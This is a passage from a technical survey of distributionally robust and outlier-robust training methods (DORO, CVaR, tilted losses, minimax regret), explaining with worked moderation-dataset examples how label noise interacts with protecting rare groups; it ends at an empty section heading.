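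| Trimmed fraction ε | Mislabeled in tail | Rare harmful in tail | Ordinary in tail | Rare share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 50 | 250 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 345 | 25% |
| 2% | 0 | 50 | 440 | 51% |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 488 | 0% |

Here, setting ε to the noise rate of 2% removes every wrong label, and the rare comments then account for half the pull. An ε of 1% is too low but still helps. An ε of 2.5% meets the condition that ε be no lower than the noise rate, but DORO then sets aside all the rare comments as well, because they rank directly after the mislabeled ones and make up only 0.5% of the set. The objective then has the same value whether or not the model has learned to recognize coded threats.

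Now suppose the losses are reversed, with 3.0 for the rare comments and 2.0 for the mislabeled ones. This is plausible if annotators make most of their mistakes on borderline comments, where the model's predictions are uncertain, while the model confidently classifies the coded threats as harmless. With ε at 2%, DORO removes all 50 rare comments and 150 of the mislabeled ones, leaving the other 50 mislabeled comments in the tail. With ε at 0.5%, it would remove every rare comment and leave all 200 mislabeled ones, which is worse than not trimming.

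DORO uses only the losses, so it cannot tell these cases apart, but the developer can do so with a hand audit. After the reviewers relabel their 100 comments, the developer can compare the losses of the comments they found mislabeled with the losses of the rare ones. If the two ranges overlap heavily, no value of ε will separate the two groups.

Trimming has a larger effect under chi-squared DRO, whose weighting is steeper. With the original losses and α at 25%, an ε of 1% lowers the mislabeled comments' share of the weight from 42% to 28% and raises the rare comments' share from 7% to 9%. An ε of 2% removes all the mislabeled comments, and the steeper weighting then favors the rare comments that the developer wanted to protect, giving them 22% of the weight. CVaR with the same α and ε would give them only 2%.

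These figures treat the whole dataset as one batch, but the number of mislabeled comments varies between real batches. A random batch of 128 contains 2.56 of them on average, and DORO with ε at 2% trims two comments. About 27% of batches have fewer than two mislabeled comments, so DORO trims one or two correctly labeled ones, starting with any rare ones. About 47% have more than two, and the surplus stays in the tail. Even though ε equals the noise rate, a mislabeled comment escapes trimming about 35% of the time it is drawn, and a rare one is among those trimmed about 22% of the time.

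### DORO's scores in 2021

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO with a small network on COMPAS, the image model ResNet-18 on CelebA, and the language model BERT-base on CivilComments. For each method, they searched for the α and ε with the best worst-group accuracy, and they used a validation set with known groups to pick the best point in each training run. The table shows the mean worst-group accuracy with 95% confidence intervals, over ten runs on COMPAS and CelebA, and five on CivilComments.

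| Worst-group accuracy (%) | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-squared DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

The gain from trimming is clearest on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 18 points higher with CVaR-DORO than with average-loss training and about 6 points higher than with plain CVaR, although the intervals for the two CVaR methods almost touch. CVaR-DORO's average accuracy was 92.9%, about ten points above plain CVaR and two below average-loss training. For chi-squared DRO, trimming added only half a point to worst-group accuracy, well within the margin of error.

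On CivilComments, CVaR-DORO was 3.4 points ahead of average-loss training, but the uncertainty in that difference is about as large. On COMPAS, the two DORO methods gained 0.3 and 0.4 points over average-loss training. The COMPAS test set has roughly 2,160 people, so even if all of them were in the worst group, each gain would amount to fewer than ten people.

The best results on COMPAS came with ε at 20% and α at 50%, so CVaR-DORO averaged the losses between the 40% and 80% quantiles. This is hardly a tail objective, since it skips the fifth of people whom the model predicts worst. The models misclassified about 31% of people, so that fifth probably contained most of their errors. The small gain therefore came from ignoring cases that the model probably could not predict, rather than concentrating on them.

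One comparison on CelebA is hard to explain by outliers alone. At the same α of 20%, CVaR scored 49.9% without trimming and 72.2% with ε at 0.5%. Trimming removed two images from each batch of 400, which carry about 2.5% of the weight in a tail of 80. Chi-squared DRO should be more exposed to outliers, but with the same α and ε it rose only from 63.4% to 65.4%. Training on CelebA was also very unstable, so part of CVaR's 22-point gain may come from when the model happened to do well in each run.

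Trimming made training steadier. With ε at 1%, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs on CelebA fell by about a fifth for CVaR, to 16.8 points, and by about a third for chi-squared DRO, to 13.0. The standard deviation of average accuracy fell by more than half for both, to 4.0 and 1.6 points. Average-loss training was still steadier on both measures.

When Zhai and colleagues kept α at 20% and varied ε, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose at first, peaked at 0.5% and then fell. They conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise. But the size of the smallest group may matter as much. About 814 images make up 0.5% of the training set, and only 1,387 images in the set show blond men. A larger ε could remove most of those if their losses are high. The best ε balances the outliers removed against the rare examples lost, so it can be well below the noise rate and is an unreliable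 estimate of it.

With ε fixed at 1%, both DORO methods did best at an α of 25% and worse at 30%. The best α was roughly thirty times the smallest group's share of the data, probably in part because of batch size. With α at 0.8% and ε at 1%, DORO would set aside 4 images in a batch of 400 and train on only 3.

### You and Liu's theorem on trimming

You and Liu prove that trimming some of the largest losses is necessary and sufficient for a basic kind of robustness in regression, called qualitative robustness. An estimator is qualitatively robust if, with enough data, a small enough change in the data distribution moves the fitted parameters only slightly. They measure the change with the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are close under this distance if one can be turned into the other by moving most of the data a little and a small share of it anywhere.

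They show that regression with interval CVaR is qualitatively robust if and only if the upper quantile b is below 1. For CVaR-DORO, this means ε must be above zero.

The proof that trimming is necessary constructs a harmful outlier. For any limit on the size of the fitted parameters, it takes a model beyond that limit and adds a tiny share of data at a single point, which this model fits perfectly and every model within the limit misses by an enormous margin. Because the loss has no upper bound, the point can be so extreme that its loss outweighs everything else, however small its share of the data. The estimator then has to move beyond the limit. With trimming, a share smaller than ε can drop out of the calculation entirely, so it can no longer force the estimator past the limit.

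The result does not depend on the lower quantile a. A tail objective can therefore concentrate on high losses and still be robust in this sense, provided it excludes the very highest. Average-loss training does no trimming, so it is not robust in this sense.

The theorem requires that the loss be continuous and grow without limit as the prediction error grows, and that the fitted parameters stay within a bounded region when the data change slightly. You and Liu verify the second condition for several kinds of regression, including linear models and, under further assumptions, exponential models. They do not cover neural network classifiers such as those in the DORO experiments.

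The theorem also offers less protection than "if and only if" might suggest. Any ε above zero qualifies, even one far below the noise rate, because the theorem only covers changes in the distribution that are small enough for that ε. Adding a rare group to the data is also a small change in the distribution. If the group is small enough, a qualitatively robust estimator must give almost the same fit with or without it, whether its members are mistakes or coded threats.

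You and Liu also bound the error when an adversary replaces a fixed share of the sample. Comparable earlier work on linear regression first filtered out examples with unusual inputs. You and Liu's bound does not require this filtering, which brought only limited benefits in their experiments. Avoiding it is useful for protecting a rare group, since that group's inputs may be the unusual ones. Zhai and colleagues prove bounds for DORO itself, but the protection these bounds give depends on the size of the smallest group.

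### Several minima, early training and two settings

Trimming makes the training objective non-convex, even when the loss on each example is convex. Suppose the task is to estimate one number from the values 0, 1 and 10, with a squared loss. The average loss has a single minimum at the mean, about 3.7. Trimming drops the largest loss and averages the other two. Starting from an estimate of 4, the value 10 is farthest away, so its loss is dropped and training settles at 0.5. Starting from 8, the value 0 is farthest away, so its loss is dropped and training settles at 5.5. The solution at 0.5 has a much lower loss, but gradient descent from 8 will not reach it, because the loss rises on the way there.

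A large model has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Neural networks usually learn common patterns first, so rare examples are likely to have high losses early in training. If DORO drops them, they produce no gradient, their losses stay high, and DORO drops them again. Choosing which examples to drop afresh in every batch helps only if the model can learn to handle the rare ones from other examples. This may happen for a coded threat that uses ordinary threatening words, but not for one whose key phrase appears only in other coded threats, unless DORO happens to keep a few of those in some batches.

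Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the DORO objective is generally difficult to minimize for neural networks. They based their algorithm on an earlier trimming method, whose developers proved that it reaches the right answer only for a few simple problems. Starting with average-loss training and adding trimming later may give the model some chance to learn rare examples first, but also gives it more time to memorize wrong labels.

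The two settings also interact. Suppose the developer of the moderation model sets α to 0.5%, the true share of rare comments. The tail then contains 49 comments, which are all rare harmful ones if ε is 2%, all mislabeled if ε is 1.5%, and all ordinary if ε is 2.5%. With α at 5% and ε at 1.5%, the tail contains 50 mislabeled comments but also all 50 rare ones. An uncertain noise rate is therefore another reason to choose an α well above the size of the smallest group. Testing five values of each setting takes 25 training runs, not counting repeats to allow for random variation.

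### Tilted losses

Trimming either keeps an example or removes it. A tilted loss changes its weight gradually. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss with

R(t) = (1/t) · log( average of exp(t · loss) )

where t is the tilt. In the gradient of R(t), each example has a weight proportional to exp(t · loss). A positive tilt is the exponential weighting already discussed, with t equal to 1/τ. As t approaches zero, the formula returns to the average loss. A negative tilt reduces the weight of high-loss examples, which limits the damage from outliers.

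With only one tilt, the developer has to decide whether to give high losses more weight or less. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, illustrate the choice with artificial data and models that learn from one example at a time. With single examples, the logarithm and exponential in the ordinary formula cancel out and the tilt has no effect, so they drop the logarithm. In both of their tests, 90% of the points lie near one line and 10% near another. In the regression test, the 10% are contamination, and a tilt of −0.5 helps the model recover the main line. In the classification test, the 10% are the rare class that the model should find. With a tilt of −0.2, the model misses about half of them, while with a tilt of 0.2 it finds nearly all but raises more false alarms. The correct sign depends on what the unusual points are, which the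 developer cannot tell from the losses.

A newer comparison found little benefit from a single tilt. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, tested it on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs and allowed either sign during tuning. When they chose the settings on clean images, the error rate was 26.0%, against 25.1% for average-loss training. When they chose them on the same kinds of corruption as in the test, it was 24.4%. They also trained a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, on conversations about helpfulness and tested it on conversations about harmlessness. The tilt made almost no difference, with an error of 49.2% against 49.0% for average-loss training. These experiments changed the test conditions rather than the training labels, so they show little about how well a tilt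 works when some labels are wrong.

Li and colleagues avoid the single choice of sign with a two-level objective, which requires a group label for each example. It first calculates a tilted loss within each group with an inner tilt s, then combines the groups with an outer tilt t:

inner loss of a group = (1/s) · log( average over the group of exp(s · loss) )

total = (1/t) · log( Σ over groups of (the group's share of the data) · exp(t · its inner loss) )

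A negative s discounts outliers within each group, and a positive t emphasizes the groups that still do badly.

Suppose the moderation company has sorted 60 of its comments into a "coded language" group: the 50 real threats, each with a loss of 2.0, and 10 harmless comments wrongly labeled "harmful", each with a loss of 3.0. The other 9,940 comments form a second group. With s at −2, each mislabeled comment in the small group gets 13.5% as much weight as a real threat. With t at 2, the small group's share of the total weight rises from 0.6% to about 24%. The threats get about 23% of the total weight, and all 200 mislabeled comments together get about 0.6%. Ordinary exponential weighting with a tilt of 2 gives the mislabeled comments 85% of the total weight.

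Li and colleagues tested the method on HIV-1, a small biological dataset, using its two classes as the groups. They reduced the rare class to one example for every 20 in the common class, then randomly reshuffled 30% of the labels.

| Accuracy on the rare class (%) | Clean labels | 30% reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 50.3 | 24.0 |
| A form of DRO | 62.2 | 5.1 |
| Focal loss | 80.6 | 56.5 |
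| Two-level tilt | 83.6 | 77.8 |

The DRO method outperformed average-loss training when labels were clean but did far worse when they were noisy. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly, also lost a lot of accuracy. The two-level tilt lost only six points, and its overall accuracy with noisy labels was 90.0%, compared with 83.1% for average-loss training.

If Li and colleagues shuffled the selected labels, the noise was less severe than 30% suggests, because most common-class examples would have received another common-class label. Only about 3% of all labels would then be wrong. But about 29% of the examples labeled as rare would be mislabeled, so the test is still hard for that class. Most labels there would still be correct, as the inner tilt requires.

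The groups can also be annotators. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, 20 of whom were always right and 80 of whom chose labels at random. Reducing the weight of annotators whose labels had high losses gave 82.5% accuracy, about the same as removing all the unreliable labels. On HIV-1, with ten annotators, three of whom chose labels at random, they combined this method with extra weight for the worse class and reached 80.6% accuracy on the rare class. Judging annotators by their overall record can identify a careless one without reducing the weight of every unusual comment that a careful one labels, but it could also penalize a specialist who receives all the hardest comments.

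Li and colleagues mostly tested random noise, and they warn that a model trained with a negative tilt can fit the noise instead of the real pattern when errors are structured and very common. The choice of groups matters just as much. The inner tilt protected the coded threats because most comments in their group were threats with similar losses. If the group had been half threats and half ordinary comments with a loss of 0.1, an inner tilt of −2 would have given each threat about 2% of an ordinary comment's weight.

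## Checking whether the rare group is large enough to protect

Trimming and tilting work only if the developer guesses correctly which high-loss comments are mislabeled, and in some datasets no training method can do better than guess. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 comments contain the same unfamiliar phrase, and annotators labeled all 50 harmful. The phrase might be a coded threat, in which case the labels are right, or harmless slang that the annotators misunderstood, in which case all 50 labels are wrong. The training data are identical in both cases, so any given training method produces the same model. If that model flags the phrase, it is wrong about every such comment if the phrase is harmless, and if it doesn't, it misses every such comment if the phrase is a threat.

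The model can hedge by giving the phrase a probability p of being harmful. Its loss on these comments is then −log(p) if the phrase is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is not. The larger of the two losses is lowest at p = 50%, where both are 0.69, so the best hedge is no more informative than a coin toss. Collecting more comments in the same way does not help, because a million comments would contain about 5,000 with the phrase, all with the same label.

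### What a remedy has to add

The argument depends on three premises:

- Errors can fall anywhere, including all on one phrase and all in one direction.
- The noise rate can be as high as the group's share of the data, here 0.5%.
- The developer knows nothing beyond the training set.

Even a noise rate of half the group's share of the dataset can make it impossible to tell which labels are correct. If 25 of the 50 comments are labeled "harmful" and 25 "harmless", then 25 errors explain the data equally well whether the comments are all harmful or all harmless. Correct labels are certain to be the majority in a group only if the group is more than twice as large as the total number of errors. With 200 errors in the dataset, the group would need more than 400 comments.

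A remedy can do better than guessing only if it makes one of these premises false, usually by adding an assumption or a new source of information.

| Remedy | What it adds | When it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | The assumption that high-loss labels are right | The phrase is harmless |
| DORO | The assumption that mistakes have higher losses than rare examples | The phrase is a threat and has the highest losses |
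| Two-level tilt | Group labels, and the assumption that most labels in each group are right | Most labels in the group are wrong |
| Less weight for unreliable annotators | Annotator identities, and the assumption that careless annotators also make errors elsewhere | Careful annotators share the same misunderstanding |

Other remedies use outside information, such as a trusted sample or an expert who knows the slang. The theorems below assume the developer has no such information and show how the possible damage depends on the noise rate and the size of the group.

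### How close DORO comes to the best clean model

Zhai and colleagues compare the model that minimizes CVaR-DORO with the model that has the lowest CVaR on clean data. They assume random contamination and a trimmed fraction ε no smaller than the noise rate. They also assume that the clean losses have a bounded 2k-th moment, meaning that the average of loss^(2k) is at most σ^(2k). A larger k rules out more extreme losses. The gap in clean CVaR between the two models is then at most

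(1 + 1/(2k − 1)) · (σ/α) · (ε/(1 − ε))^(1 − 1/(2k))

For small ε, the gap is of order ε^(1 − 1/(2k)). The main theorem treats everything that depends on α and k as a constant, but the proof in the appendix shows that this constant contains a factor of 1/α, so halving the tail fraction α doubles the possible gap.

For k = 1, where the mean squared loss is at most σ², the formula can be derived as follows. The distribution that DORO treats as clean can differ from the true one on up to ε/(1 − ε) of the data, which may hide high losses. For any loss level M, the part of these losses below M adds at most M · ε/(1 − ε) to the average, and the part above M adds at most σ²/M, because large losses must be rare if their mean square is limited. Choosing M to minimize the sum gives 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). For CVaR, this is divided by α, because an error averaged over the whole dataset becomes 1/α times as large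 when it falls entirely within the tail.

With α at 5% and ε at 0.5%, the limit on the gap is 2.8σ for k = 1 and 0.50σ for k = 2. If the loss can never exceed σ, which corresponds to infinite k, the limit is 0.10σ. Because σ also rises with k, the limit shrinks by less than these multiples of σ do.

For chi-squared DRO, the corresponding gap is of order ε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)), and the proof requires k greater than 1. At k = 2, cutting the noise rate ε to a sixteenth reduces the gap to about an eighth for CVaR but only to about half for chi-squared DRO. This is another reason to prefer CVaR when labels are unreliable.

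Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case, again by comparing two worlds. Suppose the developer has to choose between two models. Model C has a loss of 2.8 on 0.5% of the training examples and no loss on the rest. Model D has a loss of 0.14 on every example. If the 0.5% are genuine, model C has a CVaR of 0.28 at α = 5%, twice that of model D. If they are outliers that will never appear in use, model C has no loss in use and model D still has a loss of 0.14. The training data are the same in both worlds, so whichever model the developer chooses, it will be 0.14 worse than the other in one of them.

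When outliers come from random contamination, a model's errors on them do no harm later, but learning them makes the model perform worse on other examples.

In general, the gap in this construction is

½ · (σ/α) · (noise rate)^(1 − 1/(2k))

For k = 1, the lower bound is about a quarter of DORO's upper limit, so DORO could be improved by at most a constant factor wherever the lower bound applies. The proof requires α to be at least ½ · (noise rate)^(1 − 1/(2k)), which is 3.5% for k = 1 and a noise rate of 0.5%. CelebA's smallest group is about 0.8% of the data, which is below this minimum. The same construction still works for a group this small if model D's loss is σ, and it leaves a gap of at least σ in one of the two worlds.

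### The bound on worst-group loss

A developer cares more about the loss of real groups than about CVaR. For these, Zhai and colleagues prove that

worst-group loss ≤ max{ 3 · CVaR-DORO, (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)) }

Here α is the share of the smallest group, and σ² limits the mean squared loss on clean data for every model the training could produce. The developer can measure the CVaR-DORO objective on the noisy training distribution. Because the bound is the maximum of two terms, reducing this objective to zero still leaves the other term.

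On CelebA, α is about 0.008, and Zhai and colleagues conjecture a noise rate of about 0.005. With ε at that rate, the other term is

(3/0.008) · √(0.005/0.995) · σ ≈ 26.6σ

A much simpler argument gives a tighter upper limit on a group's mean loss. A group with share α and mean loss m contributes at least α · m² to the mean squared loss. This contribution cannot exceed σ², so m is at most σ/√α, which is 11.2σ for CelebA. The limit is a case of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and holds for any model, trained or not.

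DORO's bound therefore provides new information only if its noise term is below σ/√α:

(3/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)) < 1/√α, which is the same as ε/(1 − ε) < α/9

This comparison follows directly from Zhai and colleagues' theorem, although they do not make it themselves. For CelebA, the condition requires ε to be below about 0.09%, or fewer than 145 outliers among the 162,770 training images, whereas their conjecture implies about 814. In a set of 10,000 comments, a group of 50 would satisfy the condition only if the whole set contained five or fewer errors. At a noise rate of 2%, the group would have to make up more than 18% of the data.

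In the second version of the moderation example, the 50 rare comments have a mean loss of 2.0. For these comments, the clean counterpart of σ is about 0.17, so the simple limit is 2.4. With ε at 2%, the noise term in DORO's bound is 14.6.

Part of this weakness comes from how the theorem combines its terms. The proof for CVaR also gives a bound that is a sum, CVaR-DORO + (2σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)), and the same comparison then requires only that ε/(1 − ε) be below α/4. This limit rises when extreme losses are rarer, to about 0.68α at k = 2 and to α for a loss with a fixed maximum. A developer can impose such a maximum, for example by restricting the model's probabilities to between 1% and 99%, which caps the loss at 4.6. Even then, the noise rate has to be lower than the group's share, roughly as in the two-worlds argument.

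A method can still work when its bound provides no information. On CelebA, DORO improved worst-group accuracy, probably because the real outliers did less harm than the theorem allows for. But the developer can't cite the theorem as evidence that a group of this size is safe. Zhai repeats the bound in a 2025 thesis and concludes that generalizing well under a distribution shift is "extremely hard".

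### Fairness gaps in small groups

Group size also matters in fairness research, where the objective is different. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study classifiers meant to be accurate and to treat two groups alike. Each training example has a fixed probability of being open to corruption, and an adversary who knows the data, the true distribution and the learning method can replace those examples with anything. This adversary is weaker than one who can choose which examples to replace, but can still do serious damage.

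One of their measures of unfairness is the equal opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of true positives that the classifier catches. For moderation, this is the difference in how often it catches harmful comments. Let h be the share of the dataset that is both harmful and from the group with fewer harmful comments. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that for any learning method there is a task on which, with a probability of at least one half, the gap exceeds that of a better available classifier by at least

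(noise rate / (1 − noise rate)) / (2h)

up to a maximum of 1, provided that harmless comments are common enough. The gap is inversely proportional to h, so with 1% of the examples corrupted it grows quickly as the group shrinks:

| Harmful comments from the rarer group | Unavoidable extra gap |
|---|---|
| 10% of the data | 5 percentage points |
| 5% | 10 points |
| 1% | 51 points |
| 0.5% | 100 points |

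In every row, the overall error rate rises by only about one percentage point. In the last row, the classifier can catch every harmful comment from one group and none from the other.

The proof builds on a method that Kearns and Li published in 1993. The construction for a related measure, the difference in how often each group gets a positive decision, uses two unusual inputs. In one world, the first input comes from the rare group and has a positive label, while the second comes from the larger group and has a negative label. In the other world, the inputs swap groups and labels. The adversary adds copies of each input with the opposite label and group until both versions are equally common. The two worlds then produce the same training distribution but have different best classifiers.

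Tracking overall accuracy may not reveal that a classifier is unfair. In another construction, all the classifiers available to the learner are equally accurate, yet the adversary still forces the learner to choose an unfair one. The extra gap is almost as large as before if the rarer group has far fewer harmful comments than the other group.

These are worst-case results about specially constructed tasks, and some tasks are immune. For example, a classifier that flags everything has no equal opportunity gap, however corrupt the data. But Konstantinov and Lampert also describe two learning methods whose worst-case gaps match the lower bounds up to constant factors when data are unlimited. The ratio of the noise rate to the group's share of the data is therefore a fair guide to whether the group can be protected. If 1% of the data are corrupt, a group with 20% of the data can be meaningfully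 protected, but a group with 0.5% cannot.

### A method with a guarantee for linear models

Stronger guarantees are possible for simpler models and a different kind of distribution shift. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li and colleagues propose two checks for any objective meant to be robust to both outliers and distribution shift. It should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when the test distribution matches the clean training distribution, and to ordinary DRO when the training data contain no outliers.

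An earlier combined method by Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee fails the no-shift check, because its objective becomes a form of CVaR as the allowed shift approaches zero. DORO's objective reduces correctly in both cases. It is the plain tail objective when ε is zero and a trimmed average when α is 100%. But Li and colleagues object that DORO's guarantees rest on unconventional assumptions and do not recover the classical results for outlier-robust learning. They add that the theorems concern the exact minimizer of the objective, while the training algorithm has no guarantee on its error or running time.

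Their own method tolerates an adversary replacing a share ε of the training examples. It also protects against shifts within a limited Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far the data must move on average to turn one distribution into another. In the classification version, inputs can move but labels can't change. The method covers generalized linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the input features, when their losses are convex and have limited slope, as in logistic regression and support vector machines.

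For these models, the worst-case loss equals the average clean loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights, so there is no need to reweight high-loss examples. The remaining problem is to minimize the average clean loss when some of the examples are corrupt. At each step, the algorithm uses a robust estimate of a weighted average of the inputs instead of the usual average. To get this estimate, it finds the direction in which the examples vary most, gives less weight to the most extreme ones in that direction, and repeats. The final worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most order √ε times the product of the spread of the inputs, the steepness of the loss and the size of the best model's weights. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the error does not grow with the number of features if these other quantities stay fixed.

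This guarantee does little to protect the coded threats. A test set of only coded threats would contain only harmful comments, and moving the inputs can't produce such a set from a dataset in which most comments are harmless. A guarantee on the average loss is also weak for a small group. If the average loss can be off by 0.07 (√ε for ε = 0.5%) and all of that error falls on 0.5% of the comments, their mean loss can be off by 14. The robust estimate could even give the coded threats less weight if their wording makes their inputs extreme.

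### When errors are not adversarial

Konstantinov and Lampert study worst-case corruption, even though annotators do not usually coordinate their mistakes to defeat a training method. They do so because a guarantee against the worst case covers every kind of corruption, including kinds that nobody anticipated. They also point out that data from crowdsourcing or the web may contain deliberate manipulation as well as innocent errors. A moderation dataset built from user reports is an obvious target for such manipulation. For less general settings, they cite several papers that overcome label noise under specific assumptions, and others that recover fair models when only the group labels are wrong.

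If errors are independent and random, much smaller groups can be distinguished from noise. Suppose annotators flip 2% of the labels at random. The chance that they flip the labels of all 50 comments with the same phrase is 0.02^50, which is practically zero. For three similar harmless comments, the chance is 8 in a million. If the dataset consisted of about 3,300 such sets of three, the chance that at least one set would be entirely mislabeled would be under 3%. If it consisted of 5,000 pairs instead, about two pairs would be entirely mislabeled. So three or more similar comments with the same unexpected label are probably a real group if errors are random. An adversary who could choose where to place the same 200 errors, however, could leave the labels of a group of 400 evenly split.

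A training method can use this advantage only if it compares similar examples. CVaR and DORO rank each example by its own loss, so they treat 50 threats that share a phrase just like 50 unrelated mistakes with the same losses. Random errors can therefore still harm a tail objective, as they did when Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels on COMPAS.

But real errors can also cluster in one group, as when annotators fail to recognize coded threats. If annotators miss 60% of these threats, most labels in the group are wrong, however many comments the company collects. The error rate within the group therefore matters more than the overall rate. To estimate it, the developer can ask people who know the slang to relabel 30 random comments from the group. If they find three wrong labels, the group's error rate is probably below 27%, and the majority label is reliable. If they find 15, the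 true rate could be above or below 50%, and collecting more comments labeled by the same annotators would not settle which.

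## Ranking examples by loss above the achievable level

The excess loss on an example or group is its loss minus the lowest loss thought achievable on it. On sarcastic comments that divide annotators evenly, no model can get the mean loss below 0.69, and random labeling errors impose a similar limit. Suppose the current model's loss is 0.75 on the sarcastic comments and 0.60 on coded slang, where a good model could reach 0.10. Group DRO gives its weight to the sarcastic comments because their loss is higher, although training can reduce it by only 0.06, their excess loss. The excess loss on the coded slang is 0.50.

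### Minimax risk and minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, build a training objective from this idea. A model's risk on a distribution is its mean loss there. Its regret is the part of that risk that another available model could avoid:

regret of a model = its risk − the lowest risk of any available model on the same distribution

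DRO minimizes the highest risk over a set of distributions (minimax risk). Their alternative minimizes the highest regret (minimax regret).

In one example, a single number must estimate the means of two distributions under squared loss. The first distribution always gives 0.1. The second is a fair coin that gives 0 or 1, so its mean is 0.5. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Risk, constant | Risk, coin | Worst risk | Regret, constant | Regret, coin | Worst regret |
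|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6, and minimax regret chooses 0.3. Compared with 0.3, DRO's choice lowers the risk on the coin by 0.03 but raises it on the constant by 0.21. DRO still chooses 0.6 because the coin has the larger risk under both estimates, and 0.25 of that risk is noise that every estimate shares. Minimax regret subtracts this noise. If any number were allowed, DRO would choose 0.5, the coin's mean, and minimax regret would still choose 0.3, halfway between the two means.

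Minimax regret is not always the better choice. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example with three models. The first has a risk of 0 on one distribution and 1 on the other, the second has 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has slightly over 0.5 and 0.4. DRO picks the third model, which is arguably right. Minimax regret picks the second, because its worst regret is 0.5 and the third model's is slightly higher. This happens because the first model sets the target on the first distribution to zero, which neither of the other models can approach. Agarwal and Zhang note that this can happen in practice when the best model for each distribution is overfitted.

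Their guarantee is also weak for small groups. If no distribution in the set multiplies an example's weight by more than B, it guarantees only that the learned model's worst regret is within a term of order B/√n of the best possible, where n is the number of examples. Protecting 50 comments out of 10,000 requires a B of 200, so this term is 2, ignoring constants. For squared loss and a convex set of models, the term shrinks to order B/n, or 0.02.

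More recent theory supports minimax regret in regression. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) prove that DRO's regret can exceed the best achievable rate by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions, while minimax regret attains that rate. They study shifts between training and test data, not wrong labels.

### Estimating the baseline for each group

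Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss in advance. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, estimate it from the data when every example has a group label:

1. Fit a separate model to each group and record its mean loss as that group's baseline.
2. Compute each group's mean loss under the shared model and subtract the baseline.
3. Choose group weights that emphasize the largest differences, update the shared model and return to step 2.

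They prefer separate baselines to a common one because a common baseline model pulls the result toward itself.

Estimating the achievable loss requires one extra training run per group, and these baselines are easy to get wrong. A network large enough to memorize a group has a training loss of zero on it, so the excess loss equals the ordinary loss and the method becomes group DRO. The same thing happens when developers define groups partly by the recorded label, as they usually do on CelebA. Every example in such a group has the same label, so a model that always predicts that label has no loss. The baseline can measure label noise only if developers define groups by something else, such as topic or source.

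Separate baselines also can't detect consistent labeling mistakes. If annotators labeled all 50 comments containing a harmless slang phrase as "harmful", a model fitted to those comments easily learns the wrong label. The baseline is then near zero, so nearly all of the shared model's loss on them counts as excess.

### A cheaper method based on predictable errors

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, avoid the separate baselines. For squared loss, a model's risk is its average squared distance from the true mean label for each input, plus the variance of the labels around that mean. Only the first part depends on the model. To isolate it, they fit a second model, f, to the errors of the main model, h, and minimize the worst group's value of

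max over f of E[2 · (label − h(input)) · f(input) − f(input)²]

Random label noise averages to zero for any given input, so f cannot predict it. If half of a set of similar comments are labeled harmful and h predicts 0.5, the best f is zero and so is the objective, even though the squared loss is 0.25. If h predicts 0.3 instead, the errors average 0.2, the best f is 0.2, and the objective is 0.04, which is the squared distance between 0.3 and 0.5.

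They tested the method on CelebA with unequal label noise. In the two dark-haired groups, they replaced half of the labels with ones chosen by coin flip, which makes about a quarter of those groups' labels wrong. The table shows how far accuracy in the worst group fell below the best achievable for that group.

| Worst shortfall in accuracy (points) | Original labels | Noisy dark-haired groups |
|---|---|---|
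| Group DRO | 10.0 | 28.9 |
| Minimax regret | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Moment-based method | 13.3 | 10.0 |

The 28.9-point shortfall was for blond men, whose labels were all left unchanged. In each dark-haired group, a quarter of the labels were wrong, so no model can bring the group's cross-entropy loss below 0.56. Reducing the loss on blond men below 0.56 therefore does not improve the group DRO objective, even though a loss of 0.56 corresponds to giving the right label a probability of only 57%.

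The moment-based method took about 7.5 hours, compared with 12.5 for minimax regret with its four baseline models and 4.8 for group DRO. The time saved over minimax regret should grow with the number of groups. But Hastings and colleagues report no margins of error for these accuracies, and their test was favorable in that the noise changed labels without moving anyone into the wrong group. When Jo and colleagues flipped CelebA labels, mislabeled images could fill the small groups, and subtracting a baseline would not have removed them.

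### Excess loss in language modeling

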